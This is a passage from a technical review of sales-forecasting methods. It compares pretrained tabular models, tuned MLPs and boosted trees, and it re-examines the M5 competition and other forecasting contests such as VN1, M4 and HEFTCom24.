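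Pretrained models were clearly the best on half of the tables and matched the best other model on another fifth. Tuned trees and MLPs were ahead on grouped tables and on the 22 tables with more than 100,000 training rows. Pretrained models also trailed on tables split by time, but mostly because those tables were larger, with 57% having more than 100,000 rows compared with 8% of the rest. Several of the researchers develop pretrained models themselves, so they had no obvious interest in finding these weaknesses.

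TabPFN-3.5 has since taken first place overall on this benchmark. On the large, grouped and time-split tables, tuned ensembles of MLPs still score highest. On time-split and grouped tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of the other models. Conventional models therefore keep their advantage over pretrained ones mainly on large tables, where boosted trees share it with tuned networks.

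### How far the results apply to sales

Sales tables, like those in the 2022 benchmark, have sudden jumps, many useless features and columns that mean something on their own, so the benchmark's explanations of how models use columns should apply to them too. These explain why trees need little preparation, but the experiments no longer show that trees are the most accurate choice. MLPs that convert each column separately have caught up, and pretrained models have moved ahead on small tables.

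There is less evidence on forecasting itself. Purucker and colleagues left out time-series forecasting because it needs different validation. Their tables and TabReD's cover later periods, but not the task of predicting thousands of related series up to 28 days ahead from their own past. *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) tests a somewhat closer task, predicting companies' earnings changes a year ahead. TabFM was more accurate than several tree models, some of which were faster, but this is a single task with yearly data.

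Most of these benchmarks measure classification or squared error, whereas a retailer's store order depends on a high quantile of demand that is often intermittent. One exception is ScoringBench, which scores the whole predicted distribution on 101 tables cut to 3,000 rows. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first there, but that is weak evidence of how well it would predict the 97.5% quantile for an item that sells twice a week.

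The number of rows can also overstate how much independent data a table holds, because stores share the same weather, holidays and national promotions. Two years of data cover only two Christmases, however many stores the chain has. A model that fits such a table closely may be learning the peculiarities of those two years, and a random split would give it a better score for doing so.

A retailer could reasonably choose different models for different tables. A table of 5,000 past promotions, with one row per campaign and product, is well within the size range where pretrained models lead, and their slow prediction hardly matters for a few hundred new campaigns. For tens of millions of daily rows, boosted trees remain a sensible first choice because they can use all the data and predict quickly. The strongest alternative is a tuned MLP that converts each numeric column into a vector, and a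 fair comparison would test both on several periods after the training data.

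## The M5 competition and its re-analyses

M5, which ran from March to June 2020, did more than any other forecasting competition for the reputation of boosted trees in retail. It was the fifth in a series that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. Contestants chose their own models and tuning budgets, whereas researchers made those choices in the benchmarks on general tables. Tree-based models won and took most of the top places, but other forecasters have since rerun the leading methods and disputed how much of the success was due to the trees.

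### The task

Walmart supplied the daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, from January 2011 to June 2016. Under the rules in *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), each team forecast all 30,490 item-store series for 28 days. The organisers added these forecasts up to get 12,350 more, such as a product's sales in a whole state or a department's sales in one store, for a total of 42,840 series on 12 levels of aggregation. The journal version, *M5 accuracy competition* (2022), gives the same numbers.

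Besides past sales, teams received each product's average weekly price in each store and a calendar of holidays, sporting events and religious festivals. They also knew which days each state let people spend food-assistance benefits. The data did not include stock, displays or leaflets.

Until the end of May, teams forecast sales for a first period of 28 days, and Kaggle, the website that hosted the contest, showed their scores on a public leaderboard. The organisers then released the actual sales for that period, and teams forecast sales for the next 28 days, 23 May to 19 June 2016, without feedback. Only the second period counted, and each team had to choose one entry for it. The winner received $25,000.

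The competition scored forecasts by WRMSSE, which gives equal weight to each of the 12 aggregation levels. The nine levels above single products contain only 154 series, so three quarters of the score depended on 4,312 daily totals (154 series over 28 days).

The organisers ran 24 benchmark methods for comparison. The best scored 0.671. It automatically fitted a separate exponential smoothing model to each item-store series, then added up the forecasts.

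### The results

According to the preprint, 7,092 people competed in 5,507 teams. YeonJun Im, an undergraduate at a South Korean university, won with a score of 0.520, which is 22.4% lower than exponential smoothing's. The top five teams each beat smoothing by more than 20%, and the top 50 each beat it by more than 14%. Only 415 teams (7.5%) beat smoothing. Another 257 teams had submitted an entry that would have beaten it, but selected a worse one for the final score.

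The winner's advantage depended heavily on the level:

| Level | Series | Exponential smoothing | Winner | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 1 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| Store | 10 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Department in one store | 70 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| Product in all stores | 3,049 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
| Product in one store | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |
| Average of all 12 levels | 42,840 | 0.671 | 0.520 | 22% |

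The top 50 teams also beat smoothing by far more on the grand total (40% on average) than on the three product levels (3%). Those three levels account for only 6% of the winner's overall lead, and the level that drives store orders accounts for less than 2%.

A gain of 3% on single products is less meagre than it looks, because much of the error there is unavoidable. Suppose that demand for an item is steady and its daily sales vary independently around the mean with variance $\sigma^2$. A perfect forecast of the mean still has a squared error of $\sigma^2$. The day-to-day changes in the score's denominator have a mean square of $2\sigma^2$, so the perfect forecast scores

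$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2}} = 0.71$$

By this rough estimate, smoothing's error of 0.915 could have been reduced by about 0.21. The winner reduced it by 0.031, or 15% of that amount. The true minimum error depends on how far sales levels shifted between the history and the test period.

The ranking also changed with the level of aggregation. Among the top 50 teams, the overall winner ranked 11th for single products in single stores, and the runner-up ranked 48th. The team that finished 28th overall had the best forecasts of total sales. The sixth-placed team had the best forecasts at the level used for store orders, but its lead over the winner there was only 1%.

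Forecast errors for single products grew over the 28 days, while errors for totals stayed roughly constant. The forecasts behind a three-day order for a single product are therefore more accurate than the M5 averages suggest.

### How the leading teams made their forecasts

Im trained LightGBM models on pooled data: one for each store, one for each category in each store, and one for each department in each store, which makes 10 + 30 + 70 = 110 models. Im built each in a recursive and a direct version, 220 in all, and trained them on the Tweedie loss. The forecast for a food product in a Texas store, for example, was the simple average of six models, a recursive and a direct one from each kind of pool. The inputs were labels, calendar columns, events, prices and past sales.

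Im chose this combination by testing on the last four 28-day periods before the forecast and comparing both the average and the spread of the errors. The recursive models were more accurate on average but less consistent than the non-recursive ones, so Im kept both.

The second- and third-placed entries both used neural networks. Matthias Anderer, who came second with 0.528, used 50 LightGBM models with only calendar and price columns and no past sales. Anderer also forecast the 24 series on the five most aggregated levels with N-BEATS, a neural network that predicts a series from its own history, and then used multipliers to bring the totals of the LightGBM forecasts closer to the network's. Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong came third with 0.536 and used no trees. They averaged 43 versions of a recurrent neural network based on DeepAR, which reads a series day by day and feeds its own predictions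 back in. Their networks had about 100 inputs, similar to Im's, and a modified Tweedie loss.

The next two teams used LightGBM and also scored 0.536. Masanori Miyahara trained one direct model for each store and each of the four weeks ahead. Alan Lahoud trained seven recursive models, one per department, and then rescaled the forecasts so that each department's average in each store matched its average over the previous 28 days.

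Makridakis and colleagues obtained method descriptions from only 17 of the top 50 teams. Most of those 17 teams used LightGBM on pooled groups of series, much as Im did. The organisers know hardly anything about the methods of the other 5,000 or so teams. Public discussion during the contest was mostly about LightGBM, so many of the teams that lost to exponential smoothing probably used it too. M5 therefore shows that trees can win, but not how often teams that use them do well.

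### Why contestants chose trees

Januschowski and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, were surprised by the result, because neural networks had become the best method for this kind of data in their own work. They attribute the result mainly to LightGBM's convenience. Contestants could use it as a black box, so they could spend their time on features, validation and combining models. None of the leading teams reported changing its code.

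Contestants can also share features easily. If one finds that the ratio of this week's price to last month's helps, others can add that column to their tables in minutes. A component of one neural network seldom fits into another without considerable work. Trees also train quickly, so a contestant can test more ideas in a day, and experience with tuning them carries over from earlier contests. LightGBM included the Tweedie loss, which the neural forecasting packages of the time lacked, so Jeon and Seong had to program it themselves.

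Januschowski and colleagues ran two neural networks on the M5 data to show how fragile such models could be, and compared them with the winner of the separate uncertainty contest, which also used LightGBM. The scores are weighted pinball losses for single products in single stores. MQCNN, one of the two networks, predicts the quantiles directly.

| Quantile | Contest winner | DeepAR, default | DeepAR, one setting changed | MQCNN, default |
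|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.698 | 0.766 | 0.705 | 0.712 |
| 97.5% | 0.182 | 0.430 | 0.202 | 0.213 |
| 99.5% | 0.055 | 0.310 | 0.074 | 0.084 |
| Mean of all nine | 0.336 | 0.440 | 0.347 | 0.351 |

The setting was the probability distribution that DeepAR uses for each day's sales. The default, Student's t, is a symmetric bell curve with heavy tails, so it gives some probability to negative and fractional sales. The alternative, the negative binomial, covers only whole numbers from zero upwards and lets the variance exceed the mean, as it usually does in shop sales. Switching to the negative binomial cut DeepAR's error from 31% above the winner's to 3% above. Most of the extra error had been in the upper quantiles, which determine safety stock.

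A forecaster used to sales counts would probably have chosen the negative binomial from the start, but a contestant without that experience would have seen a poor first score and had no way of knowing whether the model or a single setting was at fault. The test supports the view that trees were easier to use well, and it suggests that they were only slightly more accurate than a suitable network. It slightly favours the networks, because the Amazon researchers ran it after the contest, when the test data were public.

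Amazon used random forests for products with little sales history until it replaced them with neural networks, a change that took intensive research. The Amazon researchers consider trees particularly attractive for smaller applications where time matters.

### Five test periods instead of one

A contest with a single 28-day test period may reward luck. Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, tested this by repeating the contest on five successive periods, the last being the contest's own. They trained recursive and direct versions of a single LightGBM model on all 30,490 series, using features from Im's solution. Each version forecast single products and added up the forecasts.

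They compared these with three other approaches. One was a lasso regression for each item-store series, with prices and calendar columns but no past sales. Another fitted a lasso to each of the 42,840 series, totals included, and reconciled the forecasts. It had the highest overall error in all five periods, so the tables below omit it. The third, called middle-out, used LightGBM to forecast the 70 store-department series and divided each forecast among the products according to their sales in the previous four weeks. The table shows the errors on the grand total and on single products in single stores:

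| Period in 2016 | Total, recursive | Total, direct | Total, middle-out | Item-store, recursive | Item-store, direct | Item-store, lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–28 February | 0.400 | 0.561 | 0.298 | 0.817 | 0.827 | 0.907 |
| 29 February–27 March | 0.558 | 0.550 | 0.410 | 0.824 | 0.852 | 0.930 |
| 28 March–24 April | 0.589 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| 25 April–22 May | 0.213 | 0.565 | 0.368 | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.907 |
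| 23 May–19 June | 0.537 | 0.188 | 0.277 | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.953 |

For single products in single stores, the recursive LightGBM model was the most accurate in all five periods, with errors 9 to 11% below those of the lasso. But the lasso was a weak benchmark. In the contest's period it had a higher error than exponential smoothing (0.953 against 0.915), which LightGBM beat by only 5%. Ma and Fildes did not test exponential smoothing on the other four periods.

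The results for the grand total are erratic. The recursive model was the best of the three in the fourth period and the worst in the fifth, and the direct model did the opposite. The public leaderboard used the fourth period, so a team that picked its model by leaderboard score would have chosen the one that did worst in the next period. Miyahara's team was surprised to finish fourth, because its direct models had done poorly in most of its own tests.

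Ma and Fildes trace the swings to the weakness of bottom-up forecasting, that errors shared by many series do not cancel in the total. If $e_i$ is the forecast error for series $i$, the variance of the error of the total is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(e_i)+2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(e_i,e_j)$$

Training on single products reduces only the first sum. The second contains about 465 million pairs of series, and the loss function does not include it. If all 30,490 errors have the same variance, a correlation of 0.001 between every pair makes the variance of the total error 31 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated errors, and its typical size 5.6 times as large, even though the errors for individual products are no larger. These correlations can come from bad weather that affects every store, or from a model that forecasts slightly low everywhere.

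The measured correlations fit this account. In the fourth period, the recursive model's errors had the lowest average correlation of the three LightGBM models. In the fifth, they had the highest for the largest aggregates. Over all five periods, the middle-out model's errors had the lowest correlation.

The next table gives the WRMSSE over all 12 levels, averaged over the five periods. The results for the winner's 220 models come from a rerun of Im's published code. The last row shows the result of reconciling the middle-out forecasts for the nine upper levels with the recursive forecasts for the three product levels.

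| Method | Mean of five periods | Best period | Worst period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso for each series | 0.696 | 0.592 | 0.852 |
| One LightGBM model, recursive | 0.612 | 0.477 | 0.669 |
| One LightGBM model, direct | 0.608 | 0.510 | 0.683 |
| Winner's 220 LightGBM models | 0.584 | 0.518 | 0.634 |
| LightGBM, middle-out | 0.563 | 0.509 | 0.631 |
| Middle-out and recursive, reconciled | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.621 |

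Ma and Fildes call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery" and recommend that future contests use several test periods. They also question Anderer and Lahoud's adjustments, which the organisers had listed among the reasons for success. N-BEATS forecast total sales less accurately than the direct LightGBM model in both periods they checked, so there is no consistent evidence that matching the N-BEATS totals helps.

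These findings weaken the case for adding up product forecasts to get totals, and for reading much into the order of the top teams. They do little to weaken the case for trees, since the steadier methods also use LightGBM. Kolassa accepts that the contest encourages teams to take risks, because a team that would otherwise finish 20th loses nothing by submitting a bolder forecast that might reach the top ten. But Kolassa thinks this alone cannot explain why boosted trees did well so consistently.

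### How strong the simple methods were

Kolassa also thinks the organisers gave exponential smoothing too little attention. Im's forecasts had a lower squared error than smoothing on only 58.5% of the series, and smoothing beat all of the top five teams on 19.3%. Anderer's forecasts beat smoothing on 6.7%, probably because they were whole numbers. If an item's sales are Poisson-distributed with a mean of 0.3 units a day, a forecast of 0 has an expected squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 0.3. Smoothing had a better average rank over all series than nine of the top 50 teams, including Anderer's.

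In the M5, 7.5% of teams beat exponential smoothing, and Kolassa suggests, half-seriously, treating that share as the prior probability that a new project will do so. Kolassa concedes that most teams submitted only one entry and may never have worked seriously on the task, but adds that beating smoothing then evidently takes more than putting together a standard machine-learning program. A company that assigns an experienced analyst for several months has much better odds than 7.5%, but it should still run exponential smoothing alongside to see how much the extra work improves the forecasts.

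Walmart's pricing may have made smoothing look good. The company keeps prices low every day and relies little on promotions, so past sales are a better guide to future sales than they are at most retailers. Where promotions cause large swings, smoothing should do worse, and models that use the promotion plan should gain more. Kolassa therefore hopes that future contests will include promotions.

Theodorou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data*, seem to disagree. They compared statistical features of the M5 series with those of series from two grocery retailers, Corporación Favorita and a large Greek supermarket chain. They found only minor discrepancies and concluded that the M5 data are representative. Seaman and Bowman (2022), in *Applicability of the M5 to Forecasting at Walmart*, likewise write that the contest closely parallels industrial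 forecasting.

The two positions are compatible, because series from different retailers can be similarly volatile and have similar numbers of zeros even when the causes of the volatility differ. A spike may be due to chance at one chain and to a half-price offer that the planner knew about weeks before at another. Comparing the series does not reveal these causes. M5 is therefore probably a fair guide to how noisy shop sales are, but it may understate the value of promotion data.

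### The uncertainty contest

*The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) describes the parallel contest, in which teams forecast nine quantiles for each of the 42,840 series. The score was a pinball loss, scaled and weighted much like the WRMSSE. LightGBM won again, scoring 0.154 against 0.159 for the runner-up, and a recurrent neural network came third.

At the level of single products in single stores, though, the best entry used neither trees nor neural networks. de Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021), in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, came sixth overall among 909 entries with a version of exponential smoothing. Their model multiplies a level $z_t$ for each item by a seasonal factor $l_t$ to get the expected sales, and updates the level from the latest sales $y_t$:

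$$z_{t+1}=\alpha\,\frac{y_t}{l_t}+(1-\alpha)\,z_t$$

Suppose an item has a level of 2, Saturday's factor is 1.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the item sells 6 units on Saturday, the adjusted sales are 6/1.5 = 4, and the new level is 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.2. Sunday's factor is 1.2, so its mean forecast is 2.64 units. The model then draws Sunday's sales from a negative binomial distribution with that mean, updates the level with the draw and continues in the same way for 28 days. Repeating the whole simulation 10,000 times gives the quantiles.

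The factors cover the weekday, the month, the day of the month and special events. De Rezende and colleagues calculated them from the whole department's sales in a store, because a single product sells too little to show a clear weekly pattern. They did not use prices.

The choice of distribution and the seasonal pattern seem to matter most for single products in single stores. Kolassa tested an even simpler method that uses each item's historical quantiles for each weekday as its forecasts. It scored 0.310 at this level, against 0.264 for the model by de Rezende and colleagues. On average over all levels it was far behind, with 0.428 against 0.162.

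### Trees, pooling, features and effort

The leading LightGBM entries differed from exponential smoothing in several ways at once. They used trees, they learned from many series together, they had prices and events as inputs, and their makers spent weeks improving them. All the classical benchmarks, by contrast, were local, and most used nothing but past sales. Scores from the contest's own test period allow a partial separation:

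| Method | Fitted to | Inputs | WRMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | all series together | past sales | 1.065 |
| Random forest | each series | past sales | 1.010 |
| Exponential smoothing | each series | past sales | 0.671 |
| Lasso | each series | prices, calendar | 0.669 |
| One LightGBM model, recursive | all series together | past sales, prices, calendar | 0.660 |
| Neural networks, third place | pooled series | past sales, prices, calendar | 0.536 |
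| Winner's 220 LightGBM models | pooled series | past sales, prices, calendar | 0.520 |
| One LightGBM model, direct | all series together | prices, calendar, some past sales | 0.510 |

Trees and pooling were not enough on their own. The organisers' pooled random forest had both, yet of the 24 benchmarks only the forecast that repeats the last day's sales did worse. The forest's inputs were the last 14 days of sales and two summary figures for each series, with no weekday, price or event data. It was trained on only three randomly chosen stretches of each series, or 91,470 rows, out of up to 58 million available in the M5 table.

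Prices and events seem to help in most comparisons, but by differing amounts. When the organisers forecast total sales with exponential smoothing and divided the result among the products, adding event and food-benefit days lowered the error score from 0.720 to 0.679. The same addition lowered ARIMA's score from 0.796 to 0.691. The lasso, which had prices and calendar columns but no pooling, scored almost exactly the same as plain smoothing.

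The rerun by Ma and Fildes gives some evidence on how much data to pool. For single products in single stores, the recursive LightGBM model had an average error over the five periods of 0.833 when trained on all stores together, 0.837 with a model for each store, 0.841 with one for each category in a store and 0.844 with one for each department in a store. More pooling helped each time, but the total difference is just over 1%, so a company short of memory loses little accuracy by splitting its table by store.

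The case for trees over other pooled models is weaker than the leaderboard suggests. The error of Jeon and Seong's neural networks was only 3% higher than the winner's, and the difference between periods is many times larger. Bojer (2022), in *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods*, reached a similar view by splitting the solutions from the uncertainty contest into components, such as the features, the choice of training rows, the validation and the method for forecasting several days ahead. The LightGBM winner and the neural network in third place differed in nearly all of these. Other contestants did well and badly with both kinds of model, so Bojer suspects that the model itself does not explain the difference in performance. Bojer recommends ablation tests, which remove or replace one component at a time and measure the change in accuracy.

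The value of effort is less clear. Im's 220 models did no better than one direct model in the contest's own period, but over five periods their average error was 4% lower and their worst result was better. That is a modest improvement for training and maintaining 220 models instead of one. Much of the other work went into the features, which the single models took from Im's solution. Nobody has tested a LightGBM model with only basic features over all five periods, though its results would be closer to what a company would get from its first attempt.

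## Other forecasting competitions

M5 used data from one retailer, one scoring measure and one test period to decide the ranking. Other contests, with different data, scoring and entrants, show a rough pattern. Since 2015, boosted trees have won or shared the win in most contests where covariates, such as promotions or weather forecasts, helped to predict the target. Neural networks and classical methods did better than boosted trees where forecasters had little information beyond each series' own past.

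### Six Kaggle contests before M5

In *Kaggle forecasting competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard (2021) reviewed six Kaggle contests held between 2014 and 2018. They compared each winner with the better of two simple methods: the no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value, and a seasonal version, which repeats the value from one season earlier. The last column shows how much lower the winner's error was than that of the better simple method.

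| Contest | Task | Series | Covariates | Winning models | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart Store Sales, 2014 | Weekly sales by department, up to 39 weeks ahead | 3,331 | Holidays, markdowns, weather, economy | Exponential smoothing, ARIMA | 27% |
| Walmart Stormy Weather, 2015 | Daily product sales around storms | 255 | Weather | Regression in two steps | 30% |
| Rossmann, 2015 | Daily store sales, up to 48 days ahead | 1,115 | Promotions, holidays, weather | Boosted trees | 74% |
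| Wikipedia, 2017 | Daily page views, up to 42 days ahead | About 145,000 | Page labels only | Neural networks | 27% |
| Favorita, 2018 | Daily product sales by store, up to 16 days ahead | About 210,000 | Promotions, holidays, oil price | Boosted trees and neural networks | 60% |
| Recruit, 2018 | Daily restaurant visitors, up to 39 days ahead | 821 | Bookings, holidays | Boosted trees and neural networks | 27% |

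Each contest used its own score, so the margins are not comparable from row to row. Rossmann's margin is so large mainly because the simple forecasts ignored promotions. The winner beat the median of past sales for the same store, weekday, year and promotion status, a method that requires no machine learning, by only 31%.

Classical methods dominated the two Walmart contests. In Store Sales, the winner removed noise by keeping only the main patterns that a department's stores had in common, then forecast each cleaned series with exponential smoothing and ARIMA. One of these models, which used exponential smoothing, would have won on its own. The third-placed entry, which averaged the two closest weeks of the previous year and adjusted them for growth, was only 4% worse. The top eight teams all shifted the data so that holidays fell in the same week every year. The top two did not use the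 data on temperatures, fuel prices and markdowns.

Contestants in the Stormy Weather contest could see sales from after each storm, so it wasn't strictly a forecasting task. Its winner estimated a smooth baseline for each series and fitted a lasso regression to the deviations, pooled across series. An entry that used XGBoost came third.

XGBoost did not exist at the time of the first Walmart contest and was still new during the second, so it is unclear whether classical methods would win them today. Bojer and Meldgaard also attribute the classical methods' success partly to the data, since whole departments sell steadily and the covariates contained little useful information.

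The winner of the Rossmann competition gave XGBoost features suited to sales data, including average past sales by weekday and promotion status, and the number of days before and after each holiday or promotion. A linear regression corrected for the trend, which trees cannot extrapolate. Combining several XGBoost models improved the score by about 5% over the best single model. Guo and Berkhahn's neural network with embeddings came third.

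Neural networks took six of the top eight places in the Wikipedia contest. The winner used recurrent networks with few inputs, mainly recent page views, weekday, country and the views a quarter, half a year and a year earlier. The eighth-place entry used classical filters and moving medians and had an error about 6% higher than the winner's. Bojer and Meldgaard suspect that boosted trees are strong because they use external information, which this contest lacked.

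The Favorita competition, which used sales data from an Ecuadorian grocery chain, is the closest precedent for M5, although Theodorou and colleagues note that promotions drive Favorita's sales. The winning team combined LightGBM with neural networks, trained a separate model for each of the 16 days ahead, and used only the latest one, three or five months of data. LenzDu, who placed fifth, reports in *5th Place Solution of Favorita Grocery Sales Forecasting* that boosted trees, a convolutional network and a recurrent network each reached the top 1% on their own. The top 25 teams' scores were so close that their order may be due to chance. Trees and networks therefore performed about equally well on this promotion-driven grocery data.

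In the competition run by Recruit, a Japanese restaurant-booking company, the winning team averaged LightGBM, XGBoost and simple neural networks. Recurrent and convolutional networks like those that had done well on Wikipedia finished between 21st and 25th, about 2% behind the winner, probably because the dataset was less than a hundredth the size of Wikipedia's or Favorita's. A classical filter came 33rd, only 2.4% behind the winner. The test period included Golden Week, a run of holidays that appeared only once in the training data. Several teams improved their forecasts considerably by relabelling the holidays as Saturdays.

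In the six contests, information known in advance, such as promotions, holidays and bookings, usually helped a great deal. Weather and economic data helped little, even though contestants had the actual weather rather than a forecast.

Before M5 ended, Bojer and Meldgaard correctly predicted that pooled boosted trees and neural networks would beat the classical benchmarks. They also expected the leading entries to combine both kinds of model, but the winning entry used only LightGBM.

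### Why a hybrid won M4

M4, held in 2018, had 100,000 series, mostly from business, and no covariates. The organisers excluded series with missing values or intermittent demand. About 95% of the series in M4 and its predecessor M3 were monthly, quarterly or yearly, with stronger trends and less noise than the Kaggle data.

Slawek Smyl won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network. For each series, the smoothing part estimates a level $\ell_t$ and a seasonal factor $s$. The network, trained on many series together, sees the recent data with both divided out and predicts a multiplier $r_h$ for each period ahead:

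$$\hat y_{t+h}=\ell_t\; s_{t+h}\; r_h$$

If a product's level is 200, December's factor is 1.3 and the network predicts 5% growth, the forecast is 200 × 1.3 × 1.05 = 273. The smoothing needs only the history of one series, while the network learns from all the series how trends usually continue. Since the formula multiplies the current level, the forecast can exceed every past value.

Without prices, promotions or product groups, trees that forecast directly could split only on past values, and the trends often led outside the range of those values. The method that came second in M4 instead used boosted trees to choose the weights for averaging several classical forecasts. Machine-learning models without such adaptations did poorly.

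M4 differed from M5 in both its trends and its lack of covariates, so its result alone cannot show which of the two hurt the accuracy of tree-based models. The Wikipedia contest suggests that covariates matter independently of trend, since its daily series also lacked them and neural networks won there too. Trend is easier to handle because changing the target is enough, as Martínez and Frías found on M4's yearly series.

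### VN1 and the no-change forecast

In VN1, held in September and October 2024, more than 250 individuals and teams forecast the weekly sales of online sellers for 13 weeks. The data had over 15,000 combinations of product and location, with prices but no promotions or stock records. Nicolas Vandeput, who organised the contest, describes the results in the journal Foresight (2025). For forecasts $f$ and actual sales $d$, the score was:

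$$\text{Score}=\frac{\sum|f-d|+\left|\sum(f-d)\right|}{\sum d}$$

The second term penalises forecasts that are too high or too low overall. If every forecast is 40% too high, the absolute error and the bias are both 40%, so the score is 80%.

| Place | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LightGBM, seasonal ARIMA, seasonal indices | 46.4% |
| 2 | LightGBM, a classical trend method (Theta) | 46.6% |
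| 3 | LightGBM, boosted classical components (MFLES) | 47.6% |
| 4 | Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural network | 47.7% |
| 5 | LightGBM, TimesFM (a pretrained forecasting model) | 48.1% |
| 12 | No-change forecast | 50.7% |
| Benchmark | Average of the last 12 weeks | 80.5% |

Only 11 entries finished ahead of the no-change forecast, and the winner's score was just 8% lower. The timing helps explain this, because the last known week ended around New Year and the test ran from January to the start of April. The 12-week average included the busy weeks before Christmas, so it was much too high, while the latest week was closer to normal sales. Vandeput thinks the no-change forecast would have been much less impressive a few weeks later. Even so, most contestants could have tested it in minutes, and the only one who submitted it beat more than 200 others.

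The top of the VN1 ranking repeated the M5 pattern, with LightGBM in 14 of the top 20 entries, including the first three, usually combined with other models. Most solutions ran in under ten minutes, but the winner's took more than four hours because of ARIMA, which made up 30% of the mix. Tuning seemed to matter less than features. Some entrants did well with the default settings, while an automated system that searched for 180 hours came ninth.

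In two later tests, pretrained forecasting models scored well enough to have placed first or second. Nixtla's *VN1 Forecasting Competition* reports a score of 0.4651 for TimeGPT, the company's own commercial model, which was not trained on the contest data and did not use prices. That is just ahead of the runner-up's 0.4657. Zhang's blog post *Achieving 1st Place in the VN1 Forecasting Competition with Fine-Tuned Moirai Model* reports 0.4629 for Moirai, a Salesforce model, after further training on VN1 data, compared with 0.4637 for the official winner.

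Neither was a contest entry, and both came after the test sales were public. A contestant had one submission and could not see its score, but anyone testing a model later can try several versions and publish the best. A lead of less than 0.2% could easily come from that selection alone. Zhang also writes that experiments showed the benefit of varying the length of the training windows, but does not say whether they used the contest's test weeks. Pretrained models could plausibly match the leading entries with much less work, but showing it requires forecasts made before the actual sales are known.

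In VN2, the follow-up to Vandeput's forecasting competition, entrants submitted weekly stock orders instead of forecasts. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the winning entry, which used a single CatBoost model for all series and a separate ordering rule.

### Groceries, wind and solar power

Rohlik, a Czech online grocer, ran two contests on Kaggle. According to *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the data, the 2024 orders contest had only seven daily series and a horizon of 61 days. The sales contest, which ended in 2025, had 5,390 series, a horizon of 14 days and 13 covariates known in advance, including discounts and holidays. Its sales figures were already adjusted for availability, according to *FARE* (2026). The contest therefore came closer than M5 to a grocer's real problem, though contestants did not have to detect empty shelves. It was scored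 by a weighted absolute error, which gave some products more influence than others, as the entrant mert-byrktr (2025) describes in *rohlik-2024*. Kaggle doesn't require contestants to publish their methods, and the ranking alone does not show which type of model did best.

HEFTCom24 tested forecasts of electricity from a wind farm and from solar panels in the east of England. Every morning for three months in 2024, teams submitted nine quantiles for each half-hour of the next day. Browell, van der Meer and colleagues (2025), in *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024*, scored them by average pinball loss over the period.

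The winning team, SVK, trained separate CatBoost models for wind and solar power on each of three weather forecasts. It tuned only the number of trees and then used linear regressions to combine the predicted quantiles. Its loss was 22.2 megawatt-hours, against 23.2 for the runner-up, which also used trees. The third-placed team had a loss of 24.6, using neural networks instead of trees, with the internal representations of its own AI weather models as inputs.

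SVK reported that adding a Norwegian weather forecast cut its loss by 8% in tests on 2023 data. That is more than its lead over the runner-up, so the extra data may have decided the contest. The target was a single total, so pooling across many series cannot explain the trees' success. Their advantage here came from relating many weather inputs to power output.

*A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024* (2025) describes a student team's fourth-place entry. The team added a correction to its tree-based solar forecasts because new panels had raised capacity above its level in the training data.

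Tree-based models also did well in other contests outside retail. DrivenData reports that every winning team except the runner-up used boosted trees in its seasonal water supply contest. *1st Place Solution (private lb)* (21db, 2026) explains how, in January 2026, a team won a contest on traffic congestion in Barbados with LightGBM and features built from recent traffic.

| Contest | Year | Series | Covariates | Best model types |
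|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 2018 | 100,000 | None | Exponential smoothing with a neural network |
| VN1 | 2024 | Over 15,000 | Prices | LightGBM combined with classical methods |
| Rohlik orders | 2024 | 7 | Holidays and others | Ranking does not show |
| HEFTCom24 | 2024 | 1 | Weather forecasts | CatBoost |
| Rohlik sales | 2025 | 5,390 | Discounts, holidays and others | Ranking does not show |

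### The limits of competitions

Competitions have a great advantage over a researcher's own comparison because contestants know their preferred methods well, want to win, and cannot see the test data until they have finished. A method that wins under these conditions can clearly produce accurate forecasts. It is harder to judge whether the method is better than its rivals, because contestants choose their own tools.

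In VN1, 14 of the top 20 entrants used LightGBM, but this can't show that it gave them an advantage without knowing what share of the other entrants used it. If 70% of all entrants had used LightGBM and the choice of model made no difference, 14 of the top 20 would use it on average. Sharing notebooks also makes popular tools more popular. VN1 had a prize for the most endorsed public notebook, and Vandeput expects many contestants to adopt any early notebook that scores reasonably well. Lokad, a software company whose team came sixth in M5's uncertainty contest, mentions the criticism that participants abandon their own ideas to follow high-scoring solutions.

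HEFTCom24 is unusual because 37 teams reported their methods, including lower-ranked ones. Boosted trees, feature selection and tuning were common among the weaker teams too, and Browell and colleagues conclude that the implementation mattered most. Contestants elsewhere rarely write up their failures. One exception, though only one person's experience, appears in *Congrats to top-scorers! What models did you use?* (2024), a forum thread on a contest about mobile-network traffic, where a contestant describes improving a poor XGBoost entry by switching to historical averages and a linear trend.

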